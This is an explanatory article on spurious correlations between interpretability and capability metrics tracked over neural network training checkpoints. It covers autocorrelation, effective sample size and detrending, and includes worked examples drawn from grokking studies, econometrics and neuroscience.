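# Spurious correlation between metrics tracked over neural network training

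## What is measured during training, and what correlations are used to claim

A spurious correlation is an association between two quantities that arises without either one affecting the other, often because something else affects both. In machine learning, the problem comes up when researchers compare measurements taken repeatedly while a neural network trains. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training changes the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on example data. Almost everything about the network changes during this process, so it is easy to find two measurements that rise or fall together, but much harder to tell what the correlation is evidence for.

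### Runs, checkpoints and metrics

A run is one complete training of a model from one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in a run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) relies mainly on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. All 37 come from a single run, with each checkpoint after the first trained further from the previous one, and a second run might have gone differently.

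How much training differs between random seeds depends on the task. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 runs on each of several tasks, changing only the seed. On a small arithmetic task, some runs reached good performance thousands of epochs before others (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while all 40 runs of an image classifier went through the same sequence of stages. Runs are therefore the independent replicates, and adding checkpoints to one run does not replace them. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) computes correlations over 148 checkpoints and accordingly describes its uncertainty intervals as measuring stability within the observed training trajectory.

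An interpretability metric is a number that researchers compute from a model's weights, activations (the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an input) or gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights), and that they intend as a description of its internal structure. Effective rank is a common example. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, feed a model many texts, record the activation vector at the last word-piece of each, and work out what share pᵢ of the total variance lies along each principal axis i of the resulting cloud of points. The effective rank is

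exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and the number of dimensions if the variance is the same along every axis. In effect, it counts the directions the model uses.

A capability metric measures how well the model performs. One example from the same study is accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The study tracks both metrics over the training of Pythia, another openly released family of models, and reports that changes in effective rank and a related internal metric correlate with performance on such tests.

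A correlation across checkpoints summarises a list of pairs, one pair per checkpoint. The usual coefficient is Pearson's:

r = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)²],

where xₜ and yₜ are the two metrics at checkpoint t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all the checkpoints. It runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a straight line. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks: the smallest value of each metric becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on. It measures whether larger values of one go with larger values of the other, as *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) puts it, "without assuming a linear relationship". That freedom has a price when the checkpoints come from one run. If neither metric ever reverses direction, Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1 or −1, however different the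 two curves look.

Neither formula uses the order of the checkpoints. Shuffling the pairs does not change the coefficient, so a level correlation (a correlation of the raw values) does not indicate which metric moved first.

### Grokking and progress measures

Much of the work that compares internal metrics with performance concerns grokking, a rise in test accuracy that comes long after the model has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In their main example, division modulo 97, the training set contained half of all possible equations. The network got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to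 a million steps to become nearly perfect. The long stretch of high training accuracy and low test accuracy is the plateau, and the later rise is the transition.

The timing is very sensitive to the setup. On one task, when the training set held 25–30% of the equations, Power and colleagues found that removing a single percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. (They left it out of the headline example, to show how late the transition can start.)

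In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined whether anything builds up in a network before its accuracy suddenly jumps, using addition modulo 113 as the task. They analysed a trained network and found that it represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by combining the rotations, using waves of only five frequencies. They based two metrics on this finding. Restricted loss is the network's error when its outputs keep only the parts that belong to those five frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training data when exactly those parts are removed. The removal should barely change the error of a network that has only memorised its examples, but should greatly increase the error of one that relies on the circular method.

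Nanda and colleagues also computed both metrics at earlier points in training and divided the run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400, as the circular method formed, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but training and test loss stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the network shed what it had memorised, and test loss suddenly dropped.

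They called these metrics progress measures, a concept from earlier theoretical work, and sought ones that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition". They acknowledged that the two losses apply to small networks on one task and that the method can't predict when the transition will come. The five frequencies also come from the finished network, which further limits the use of these metrics for forecasting. In 2026 researchers use progress measures mainly to reconstruct when a mechanism formed. They hope to turn them into early warnings, though Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective.

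### Four claims that a correlation may have to carry

Suppose an interpretability metric and a capability metric correlate at 0.9 across the checkpoints of a training run. Researchers use correlations like this to support at least four different claims, and evidence that would settle one claim can be nearly irrelevant to another.

The most modest claim is that the two metrics move together. A correlation in one run establishes this for that run, but a claim about training in general needs more runs. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models in 90 runs, training existing models further on a narrower task. In each run they tracked how differently individual training examples push on the weights, along with the gap between accuracy on the training data and on held-out validation data. The association was positive in all 90 runs.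 This is strong evidence that the pattern is regular but much weaker evidence that the two metrics are connected, because unrelated quantities that each tend to grow during fine-tuning would also agree in run after run. The study therefore also checks the association after removing a linear trend, and it stays positive in 89 runs for the main version of the metric.

A metric is predictive if its value at one moment carries information about later performance. To test this, a researcher has to fix the signal and its threshold before seeing the outcome, try them on runs that weren't used to choose them, and count false alarms in runs where the event never happens. The signal should also predict better than the step number alone. Many such signals have been proposed for grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of grokking metrics, cites one paper that proposes the geometry of the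 loss landscape as an early warning and another that presents the synchronisation of circuits as a causal precursor. Hu and colleagues reported an association that could easily be mistaken for a prediction. They found that the runs that generalised fastest on modular addition had a moderate early drop in the size of their weights, about 1.7 standard deviations, while slower runs had smaller or larger drops. They used a regression to relate the course of each run to its convergence time, and said explicitly that they were not forecasting.

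A metric can also be proposed as a substitute for a test that takes more compute. The correlation must then hold across changes in how the model was trained, since a substitute is only useful for models that haven't been tested yet. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) proposes effective rank as such a substitute. Its models differed in learning rate (the size of the training steps) during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely differed at the end of that stage but did differ after the next one, and effective rank correlated strongly with the later scores. The same analysis reports that higher learning rates gave both higher rank and better later accuracy, so the learning rate itself, which is already known, might have served just as well as a proxy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) checked the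 relation more strictly by varying size, amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate across 108 models. It concluded that effective rank, there computed on the model's output matrix, is "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. Effective rank is therefore probably good enough to screen candidate models but not to replace the test.

Another claim is that the internal change causes the capability. Testing this requires changing the internal structure and seeing whether performance changes too. Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a circuit in the finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but does not establish whether the circuit's formation made the capability appear. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the formation itself.

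A metric can predict a transition without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts rain. A cause can also be useless as a predictor if it acts only at the moment of the change. Nanda and colleagues' definition of a progress measure requires both precedence and causation, so a metric has to pass two separate tests to qualify.

### What moves both metrics

A level correlation supports little because of confounding, where a third factor influences both of the quantities being compared. In a training run, the obvious third factor is training time. Time matters only because other things change along with it, above all the learning rate, the amount of data the model has seen, and the weight norm (the overall size of the weights). Each of these can affect the interpretability metric and the capability metric separately.

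The learning rate usually follows a schedule set in advance. In the OLMo and Pythia models, the sharp early collapse in effective rank that Li and colleagues observed coincides with the learning rate's ramp-up. With a fixed batch size, the amount of data seen is proportional to the step number, so no calculation on one run can separate the two. The weight norm can rise or fall during training. It rose steadily in the 40 image-classification runs of Hu and colleagues. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the weight norm and restricted loss both fell from epoch 1,400 until the end of the transition, so they would correlate strongly over that period whether or not they were causally connected.

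In that last case there are good reasons to think they are connected. Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay drives the network towards the circular method because that method solves the task with smaller weights, and their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay). The weight norm may then be part of the process under study, and an analyst who controls for it could remove the effect they were looking for. Metrics can share a trend whether or not they are connected, so the raw correlation is not enough to tell which is the case.

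Model size can confound comparisons between finished models, just as training time can confound comparisons between checkpoints from a single run. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examines whether models that represent different languages in similar ways also transfer skills better between languages. Within most model families, parameter count correlates with both similarity and transfer, so any association between them might come from "larger models doing everything better".

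*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) showed how common such co-movement is by measuring many quantities at once in image classifiers. One was the speed at which the neural tangent kernel changes. For each pair of inputs, this kernel records how much a small change in the weights that alters the output on one input also alters the output on the other. Another was the error barrier, measured by making two copies of a partly trained network, training them separately, and checking how much the error rose on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. Both quantities fell steeply in the first few epochs and then levelled off, as did several others. The abstract describes "a striking correlation between a diverse set of metrics over training time".

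Fort and colleagues checked one possible confounder. Their standard training recipe lowers the learning rate partway through, which alone could have slowed the kernel's change, so they repeated the experiment at a constant rate and found the same pattern. This rules out the drops in learning rate, but not the other things that change fastest at the start of training, including the error itself. The result is convincing evidence that many aspects of a network settle down at about the same time, and the paper mostly uses it that way, as material for future theory. It would be poor evidence that any one of those metrics drives another, since nearly any quantity that drops early and then flattens would have correlated with them.

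Three terms from time series analysis help to describe such curves. A trend is the slow, systematic part of a series that remains after short-term fluctuations are smoothed away, and which fluctuations count as short-term is partly the analyst's choice. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. It tends to be high between neighbouring checkpoints, because a few hundred steps of training change most of the weights very little. A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. The speed of the kernel is not stationary over the whole of training, because it starts high and falls, but after the first few epochs it settles at a roughly constant value and is much closer to stationary. Even then, its neighbouring values may be similar, since a stationary series can drift slowly around a fixed level, so removing a trend does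 not make checkpoints independent.

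## Why unrelated training curves correlate

If two metrics have nothing in common except that both drift during training, their correlation depends on how much of each metric's variation comes from that drift. In simple cases, the correlation is easy to calculate.

### Metrics with a steady trend

In the simplest case, each metric follows a straight line with some noise around it:

xₜ = α + βt + uₜ

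yₜ = γ + δt + vₜ

Here t is the number of the checkpoint, β and δ are the slopes of the two lines, and u and v are noise, independent of each other and of t. Let V be the variance of t over the checkpoints. The variance of x then has two parts, β²V from the trend and σᵤ² from the noise. The variance of y likewise consists of δ²V and σᵥ². The covariance of the two metrics is just βδV, since independent noise adds nothing to it on average. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives Pearson's coefficient:

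r ≈ βδV / √[(β²V + σᵤ²)(δ²V + σᵥ²)].

Now let f be the share of x's variance that the trend explains, β²V / (β²V + σᵤ²), and let g be the same share for y. The expression simplifies to

|r| ≈ √(f · g),

and r is positive if the metrics move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. If the trend explains 90% of the variance in each metric, the correlation is 0.90. If it explains 90% of one and only 40% of the other, the correlation is still 0.60.

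In an actual run, the noise in the two metrics will correlate a little by chance, or perhaps a lot if the metrics are connected in some way beyond the trend. Let s be the correlation between the residuals, the parts of the two metrics that remain after subtracting a fitted line from each. If f and g are the shares that the fitted lines explain, and both metrics rise, the exact relation is

r = √(f · g) + s · √[(1 − f)(1 − g)].

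With f and g both at 0.9, this comes to 0.9 + 0.1s. Since s lies between −1 and 1, the level correlation must lie between 0.8 and 1.0, even if the two metrics move in exactly opposite directions around their trends.

A small made-up example has eight checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric X | 12 | 18 | 32 | 38 | 52 | 58 | 72 | 78 |
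| Deviation of X | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Metric Y | 12 | 22 | 28 | 38 | 52 | 62 | 68 | 78 |
| Deviation of Y | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Each metric is 10 times the checkpoint number, plus or minus 2. The deviations have the same sign at four checkpoints and opposite signs at the other four, so their products add up to zero. Both metrics average 45, and Pearson's formula gives

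r = 3,960 / √(4,072 × 3,912) ≈ 0.99.

Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1. (Subtracting a fitted line from each metric brings Pearson's coefficient down to −0.11, and correlating the changes between checkpoints gives −0.26; with so few points, neither differs meaningfully from zero.)

The usual significance test gives a p-value of about one in a million, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the metrics were unrelated and the checkpoints were independent observations. The calculation is correct, but the checkpoints are far from independent, because each metric rises by about 10 from each checkpoint to the next.

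Saving 80 checkpoints over the same stretch of training, with the same amount of noise, would leave the correlation about the same but make the p-value far smaller. Testing each checkpoint on more questions would strengthen the correlation with any other drifting metric, because it reduces the noise in the capability metric and the trend then explains a larger share of its variance.

Curved trends also produce this effect, but √(f · g) is then multiplied by the correlation between the two trend shapes, which is usually high if both only ever rise. Over many evenly spaced checkpoints, a straight line correlates at 0.87 with a logarithmic curve, and also with a curve that stays flat for half the run and then jumps to a new level. If the jump comes a fifth of the way through, the correlation is 0.69. In grokking, test accuracy closely resembles such a jump, so any internal metric that grows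 steadily through the run will correlate with it quite strongly, even if the metric's growth doesn't change at the transition.

### Metrics that wander

A straight-line trend models drift that repeats from run to run, like the sequence of stages that Hu and colleagues saw in all 40 of their image classifiers. The standard model for drift specific to one run is the random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. A random walk has no preferred direction, so a second run could just as easily go the other way. Within one run, though, it can move far from its starting point and look like a trend.

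Statisticians found such correlations long before anyone trained neural networks. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, first compared the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Over those 46 years the two correlate at 0.95. By the ordinary test, that is more than six standard errors from zero, with odds of many millions to one against chance. Yule was not satisfied with the explanation that both series fell because of the passage of time, writing "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor". He thought the correlation was a fluke, and that the test badly understated how likely such flukes are because it is valid only if each year's value is independent of the year before.

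To see why flukes are so common, Yule compared each value in a ten-value sample with the sample's own average. Suppose the first value is 1,000 units above that average. If the values are independent, each of the other nine is on average 111 units below it, to balance the first, with no pattern among them. In a random walk, the second value is on average 684 units above, the fifth 53 below and the tenth 579 below, so the sample tends to slope upward or downward. Two sloping samples correlate positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't, which makes correlations near zero less common.

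Yule tested this by drawing cards from a shuffled pack and, later, numbered counters from a bag. For 600 pairs of ten-value samples of independent numbers, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts. For 600 pairs of ten-step random walks, the standard deviation was 0.51.

Yule expected smoother series to be even more prone to spurious correlation. His example was a pair of sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a tenth of a cycle, each wave is nearly a straight line, and most windows of that length give a correlation close to 1 or −1. In smooth series like these, a rise tends to follow a rise, so the changes are autocorrelated as well as the values. Many training curves probably have this property, and smoothing two noisy curves with a moving average before correlating them strengthens it.

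Economists found the same problem in regressions, which fit one series as a weighted sum of others. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks of 50 values each and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5% level was significant for roughly three-quarters of the pairs, instead of the expected five or so. The t-statistic, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error, averaged 4.5 in absolute value instead of the expected 0.8 or so. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold for significance would have to be about 11.2, not the usual 2.0.

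A second experiment used several unrelated random walks as explanatory variables at once. The test gave a false positive in 76% of simulations with one variable and 96% with five. The average adjusted R² rose from 0.26 to 0.59. An analyst who regresses test accuracy on five drifting interpretability metrics is therefore more likely to be misled than one who uses a single metric.

It would be natural to hope that longer series cure the problem, but for random walks they don't. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that the t-statistic grows without limit as the sample gets larger. The reason is visible in the formula that links it to the correlation over n checkpoints,

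t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

For independent observations, the correlation r shrinks towards zero at the same rate as √n grows, so t stays within a stable range. For random walks, r doesn't shrink, and *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains that its distribution stays the same however long the observation period. This is because a longer Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk, is statistically a stretched copy of a shorter one.

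*Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) shows that the correlation between two independent Wiener processes has a variance of 0.2405. The standard deviation is therefore 0.49, only slightly below the 0.51 that Yule got from walks of ten steps. In the paper's simulations of 10,000-step walks, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. With 10,000 independent observations, the ordinary test treats anything beyond about ±0.02 as significant. Replacing the values by ranks is unlikely to help, since two curves that trend in the same direction also rank the checkpoints in similar orders. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies rank correlations and the calibration of their tests.

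Ernst and colleagues call the correlation between random walks "volatile" and reserve "spurious" for series that depend on a third one. Not everyone makes this distinction, but it matters in practice for training runs. If two metrics only wander randomly, their correlation will be positive in some runs and negative in others, so a few more runs should reveal the problem. A shared trend that repeats in every run instead gives the correlation the same sign each time. The agreement across the 90 fine-tuning runs of Li, Fan and colleagues is therefore evidence against random wandering alone.

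### How many independent observations a run contains

Many metrics fluctuate around a stable level, with each value close to the last, rather than following a line or wandering without limit. The standard model for these is the first-order autoregressive series, in which each deviation from the average is a fixed fraction of the previous deviation plus an independent random step. That fraction is also the autocorrelation between neighbouring checkpoints. The values are independent if the fraction is 0, and the series becomes a random walk if it is 1.

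For two unrelated series of this type, with n checkpoints and autocorrelations a and b, Granger and Newbold quote a formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall for the variance of the correlation:

(1 + ab) / [n(1 − ab)].

For independent observations the variance would be about 1/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same variance as the series at hand:

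effective n = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab).

If the two metrics' autocorrelations, a and b, are both 0.95, then ab is 0.9025, and 100 checkpoints give an effective sample size of 100 × (1 − 0.9025) / (1 + 0.9025), or about 5. The autocorrelations enter the formula only as a product, so if one metric varies independently from checkpoint to checkpoint, the product is zero and the effective sample size is the full 100, however smooth the other metric is.

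As a result, the usual p-value can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the two metrics correlate at 0.5 over those 100 checkpoints. Treating the checkpoints as independent gives a p-value of roughly one in ten million. With only five independent observations, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.4, which is no evidence of a relationship. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from about 0.20 to about 0.88. The corrected figures are rough because the variance formula is an approximation that works best for long series, but the difference is far too large for this to change the conclusion.

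Strong correlations can be normal between short, unrelated series. Granger and Newbold calculate that two such series of 20 observations, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9, have an average r² of 0.47. Once both autocorrelations exceed 0.86, a correlation near zero is no longer the single most likely outcome.

Saving more checkpoints of the same run barely helps, because closer checkpoints resemble each other more. If the autocorrelation is 0.95 across one interval, then in this model it is √0.95, or about 0.975, across half an interval. The following figures apply the formula to one stretch of training at different saving rates:

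| Checkpoints saved | Autocorrelation between neighbours | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 5.1 |

Ten checkpoints carry nearly all the information about the correlation that a thousand would. Granger and Newbold similarly note that once you have 20 values of a smooth economic series, another adds very little because it is so close to the one before it. Dense checkpoints are still useful for finding when an event happened within a run.

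Training for longer does add information if the metrics keep fluctuating around the same levels. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) contrasts random walks, whose correlation can't serve as a test of independence, with pairs of independent first-order autoregressive series, whose correlation follows a normal distribution around zero once the series are long enough. The correlation between such autoregressive series shrinks as they get longer, but the ordinary significance test stays wrong because it underestimates the standard error by a factor of √[(1 + ab) / (1 − ab)], where a and b are the autoregressive coefficients. This factor does not depend on the length of the series. When a and b are both 0.95, it is 4.4, and the test will give a significant result for about two-thirds of long, unrelated pairs. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions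 with stationary series*, report the same problem for autoregressive series and for long moving averages, whatever the sample size. Metrics with no trend, for instance at the end of training, can therefore still give badly misleading p-values.

The effective sample size corrects only for autocorrelation. It describes how widely the correlation between unrelated metrics scatters around zero, but when the metrics share a trend, the correlation is not centred on zero. In the straight-line example, it is centred on 0.90. A trend also inflates the autocorrelations used in the formula, so the correction mixes the effect of the trend with that of autocorrelation. In a short stationary series, the estimated autocorrelation tends to be too low, which makes the effective sample size look too large.

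McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that economists have exaggerated the danger. Regressions between unrelated random walks usually leave strongly autocorrelated residuals, and a careful researcher would notice this and re-estimate with a correction. In McCallum's simulations of several typical cases, the corrected tests rejected the null hypothesis at close to the proper rate. This is a fair reply when researchers inspect the residuals, but a correlation across checkpoints is often reported as a coefficient alone, with no residuals to inspect. The correction also has to suit the series. It worked for the well-behaved processes McCallum simulated, but results from neuroscience suggest it can fail on data with sudden shifts.

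### How neuroscience met the same problem

Neuroscientists record the activity of brain cells over a session and compare it with something else that changes during the session, such as an animal's behaviour. Both tend to drift, so they can correlate even when they are unrelated. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, demonstrated this using public recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice, correlating each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons and exceeded 0.85 for some.

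Meijer's further checks help locate the cause. After a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running many tests, 34.7% of the neurons were still significant, so the number of tests was not the main problem. When he replaced the price with random numbers, only 4.9% of the neurons were significant, about what a 5% test should give and what the effective-sample-size formula predicts when one of the two series has no autocorrelation. Filtering out the price's slow movements greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, while filtering out its medium or fast movements slightly increased it. The same filtering check can be run on training metrics and takes little compute.

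Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten neurons each. The firing rates shifted smoothly up or down at random moments, about twice per session, with slow noise added. Harris generated a behavioural variable independently and predicted it from the ten firing rates by regression. The standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Harris also fitted an autoregressive model to each series and analysed the residuals, much as McCallum recommends. This reduced the false positives but still left too many, since a model of steady random fluctuation doesn't capture occasional shifts.

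Drift can be a single abrupt jump, which resembles grokking more than a random walk does. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a laboratory example in which the electrode moves and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, at about the same point as the task happens to change. The neuron then seems to respond to the task. Two training metrics can also correlate if each jumps once. If one jumps 40% of the way through a run and the other 60% of the way through, their correlation over evenly spaced checkpoints is 0.67, even if the jumps are unrelated.

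Testing on held-out data does not reliably prevent these false positives. Harris fitted the regression on some of the trials and checked its predictions on the rest. With randomly chosen test trials, the unrelated firing rates appeared to improve the predictions in every simulation, because each test trial had close neighbours in the training set. Holding out whole blocks of consecutive trials still gave false positives in 54% of simulations when the behavioural variable switched between two values, and in 92% when it was continuous. Predicting each block only from earlier ones reduced these rates to 1% and 61%. A model that predicts accuracy at held-out checkpoints of the same run can therefore look successful only because both curves are smooth.

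Harris argues that the difficulty begins with the definition of correlation between time series. He calls two series uncorrelated if the entire history of one is statistically independent of the entire history of the other across repeats of the experiment, not across time points. For a neural network, a repeat is another training run, so two metrics are correlated if runs in which one is unusually high, or moves unusually early, also tend to be unusual in the other. If each metric follows its own straight line, the same in every run, with independent noise, the two are uncorrelated in this sense even if the correlation between their levels is 0.90 in every run.

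## Removing the trend by regression on training time

Harris's definition of correlation requires repeating training many times, but researchers often have only one run or a handful. The usual control is then detrending, which means fitting a smooth function of training time to each metric, subtracting it, and correlating what remains. Detrending takes no extra compute, but it is a narrower test than correlating the raw metrics. It tests whether the two metrics depart from their own trends at the same checkpoints.

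### The calculation

With a straight-line trend, the researcher fits each metric separately by least squares,

x̂ₜ = a + bt and ŷₜ = c + dt,

and then computes Pearson's coefficient between the residuals xₜ − x̂ₜ and yₜ − ŷₜ. The result is the partial correlation of x and y given time. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) follows the same recipe with other control variables, regressing both quantities on indicators for the dataset or the network layer that each observation came from.

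In the earlier example with eight checkpoints, the fitted lines are 0.86 + 9.81t for metric X and 1.71 + 9.62t for metric Y. They leave these residuals:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of X | 1.33 | −2.48 | 1.71 | −2.10 | 2.10 | −1.71 | 2.48 | −1.33 |
| Residual of Y | 0.67 | 1.05 | −2.57 | −2.19 | 2.19 | 2.57 | −1.05 | −0.67 |

The products of the residuals add up to −3.05, so

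r = −3.05 / √(30.48 × 25.90) ≈ −0.11,

compared with a level correlation of 0.99.

A formula gives the same number directly from three ordinary correlations, where r_xt and r_yt are the correlations of each metric with time:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xt · r_yt) / √[(1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)].

This is the relation between trend shares and level correlation from the previous section, solved for s. It is risky to use with published figures because strong trends make the denominator tiny. In the example, the denominator is 0.007, so a level correlation 0.003 higher would have moved the partial correlation from −0.11 to about 0.32. Checking a published result this way requires the checkpoint values, because correlations rounded to two decimals are too imprecise.

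Both metrics also need to be detrended. If only X is detrended, the trend in Y still inflates Y's variance, and the correlation coefficient is close to zero even when the residuals of the two metrics agree well.

To compute a partial rank correlation, *Signatures of Steerability* ranks the variables and then regresses the ranks. This method can fail on training curves. In the eight-checkpoint example, both metrics rise at every step, so their ranks are the checkpoint numbers. A straight line fits these ranks perfectly, which makes the partial Spearman coefficient zero divided by zero. Nearly monotonic metrics are common. *TopoGeoScore* (2026), which proposes a method for selecting checkpoints that will do well on unfamiliar data, reports Spearman correlations of 0.97–0.98 between its geometric metrics and accuracy within a run. For metrics like these, a partial rank correlation depends on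 the few checkpoints where one of them briefly reversed.

A significance test on a partial correlation should use n − 2 − k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of trend terms and other controls. The test still assumes that the residuals are independent of each other. If they aren't, the effective-sample-size formula gives a better but still rough value for n when it uses the autocorrelations of the residuals instead of those of the raw metrics.

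### The shape of the trend and the choice of clock

A straight line only removes a straight trend. Suppose two unrelated metrics both rise like the logarithm of training time, fast at first and then ever more slowly, and that this curve explains 95% of the variance in each. Over many evenly spaced checkpoints, the results are:

| Trend removed | Correlation of the residuals |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
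| Linear | 0.83 |
| Quadratic | 0.68 |
| Logarithmic | 0 |

A straight line explains three-quarters of the variance of a logarithmic curve, and the remaining bend is the same in both metrics. So a correlation of 0.83 after linear detrending can come entirely from the two curves leveling off in the same way.

The same problem arises with control variables other than time. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) tested whether the number of abrupt transitions during training predicts final accuracy across image classifiers of different depths. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the partial correlation was −0.687 (p = 0.007) with depth as a linear control but −0.259 (p = 0.35) with a separate category for each architecture. The average number of transitions was 0.8 in the 18-layer network and 7.8 in both the 50-layer and 101-layer networks. A straight line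 in depth cannot fit that pattern, so the linear control probably left some of the difference between architectures in the residuals. Separate categories remove all of that difference but, as the paper points out, leave little variation to correlate.

Sudden jumps cause a different problem. In the previous section, one of two unrelated metrics jumped 40% of the way through a run and the other jumped 60% of the way through. Linear detrending changes their correlation from 0.67 to −0.19. If both metrics jump at the same checkpoint and are otherwise flat, their correlation is 1 before and after detrending, whatever caused the jumps. In grokking, the correlation after linear detrending over a whole run therefore mostly reflects whether two metrics jump at about the same time.

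A more flexible trend would fit the jump and remove it, but the jump may be the event the researcher wants to study. A polynomial with enough terms passes through every checkpoint and leaves residuals of zero.

Choosing how to measure training time is partly a choice of trend shape. Steps and epochs give identical residuals if the batch size is fixed, because one is a constant multiple of the other. A straight line in log steps, however, is a logarithmic curve in steps. Step 0 has no logarithm, so the researcher has to drop it or add a constant to every step number, and the constant chosen changes how sharply the curve bends.

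The choice between steps and log steps matters more when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced in training. If a researcher saves them at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, the last one alone accounts for about 70% of the variation in step number, so a line fitted against steps must pass close to it. In log steps the same checkpoints are evenly spaced, and no single one has that much influence on the fit.

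Another option is to transform the metric instead of training time. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression IV*, a software guide, describes taking a power or logarithm of a variable to straighten its trend before regressing it on time, but warns that this makes the results harder to interpret. Taking the logarithm is natural for a loss that falls by a roughly constant percentage per epoch, but less so for accuracy.

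Theory rarely determines the shape of the trend, so the safest approach is to choose several shapes before looking at the correlations and to report the results for all of them.

### Adding loss, weight norm or other covariates

Training time may be a poor proxy for the things that change along with it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives an example from finished models, regressing the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks against their release dates. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark, but removing its effect only lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. Models released on the same day still differ in size and training budget, and a larger size or budget could raise all of a model's scores together.

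Within a run, the obvious response is to add quantities such as the learning rate, the loss or the weight norm to both regressions as controls. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) did this in a study of how strongly small perturbations alter later training. Over ten checkpoints of one run, its sensitivity score correlated at 0.640 with the final separation between perturbed and unperturbed updates. The learning rate and the size of the weight updates correlated with that separation at 0.984 and 0.979, so step size could explain most of the effect. After controlling for both, the score still had a partial correlation of 0.692 with the growth of the perturbation (p = 0.057). This coefficient is large, but it rests on six degrees of freedom, and the p-value does not account for the dependence between checkpoints that the paper acknowledges ("Nearby checkpoints share history").

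A regression can include more controls when there are more checkpoints. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* compared a curvature measure for pairs of model components with the components' effect on each other in causal tests. It adjusted for the training step, a loss, and terms from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. For 43 pairs of circuit components, the association stayed positive in all three batches of data after adjustment for the Fisher terms. The Fisher terms are a more demanding control than the step number because adjusting for them tests whether the new metric adds anything to a simpler measure of sensitivity.

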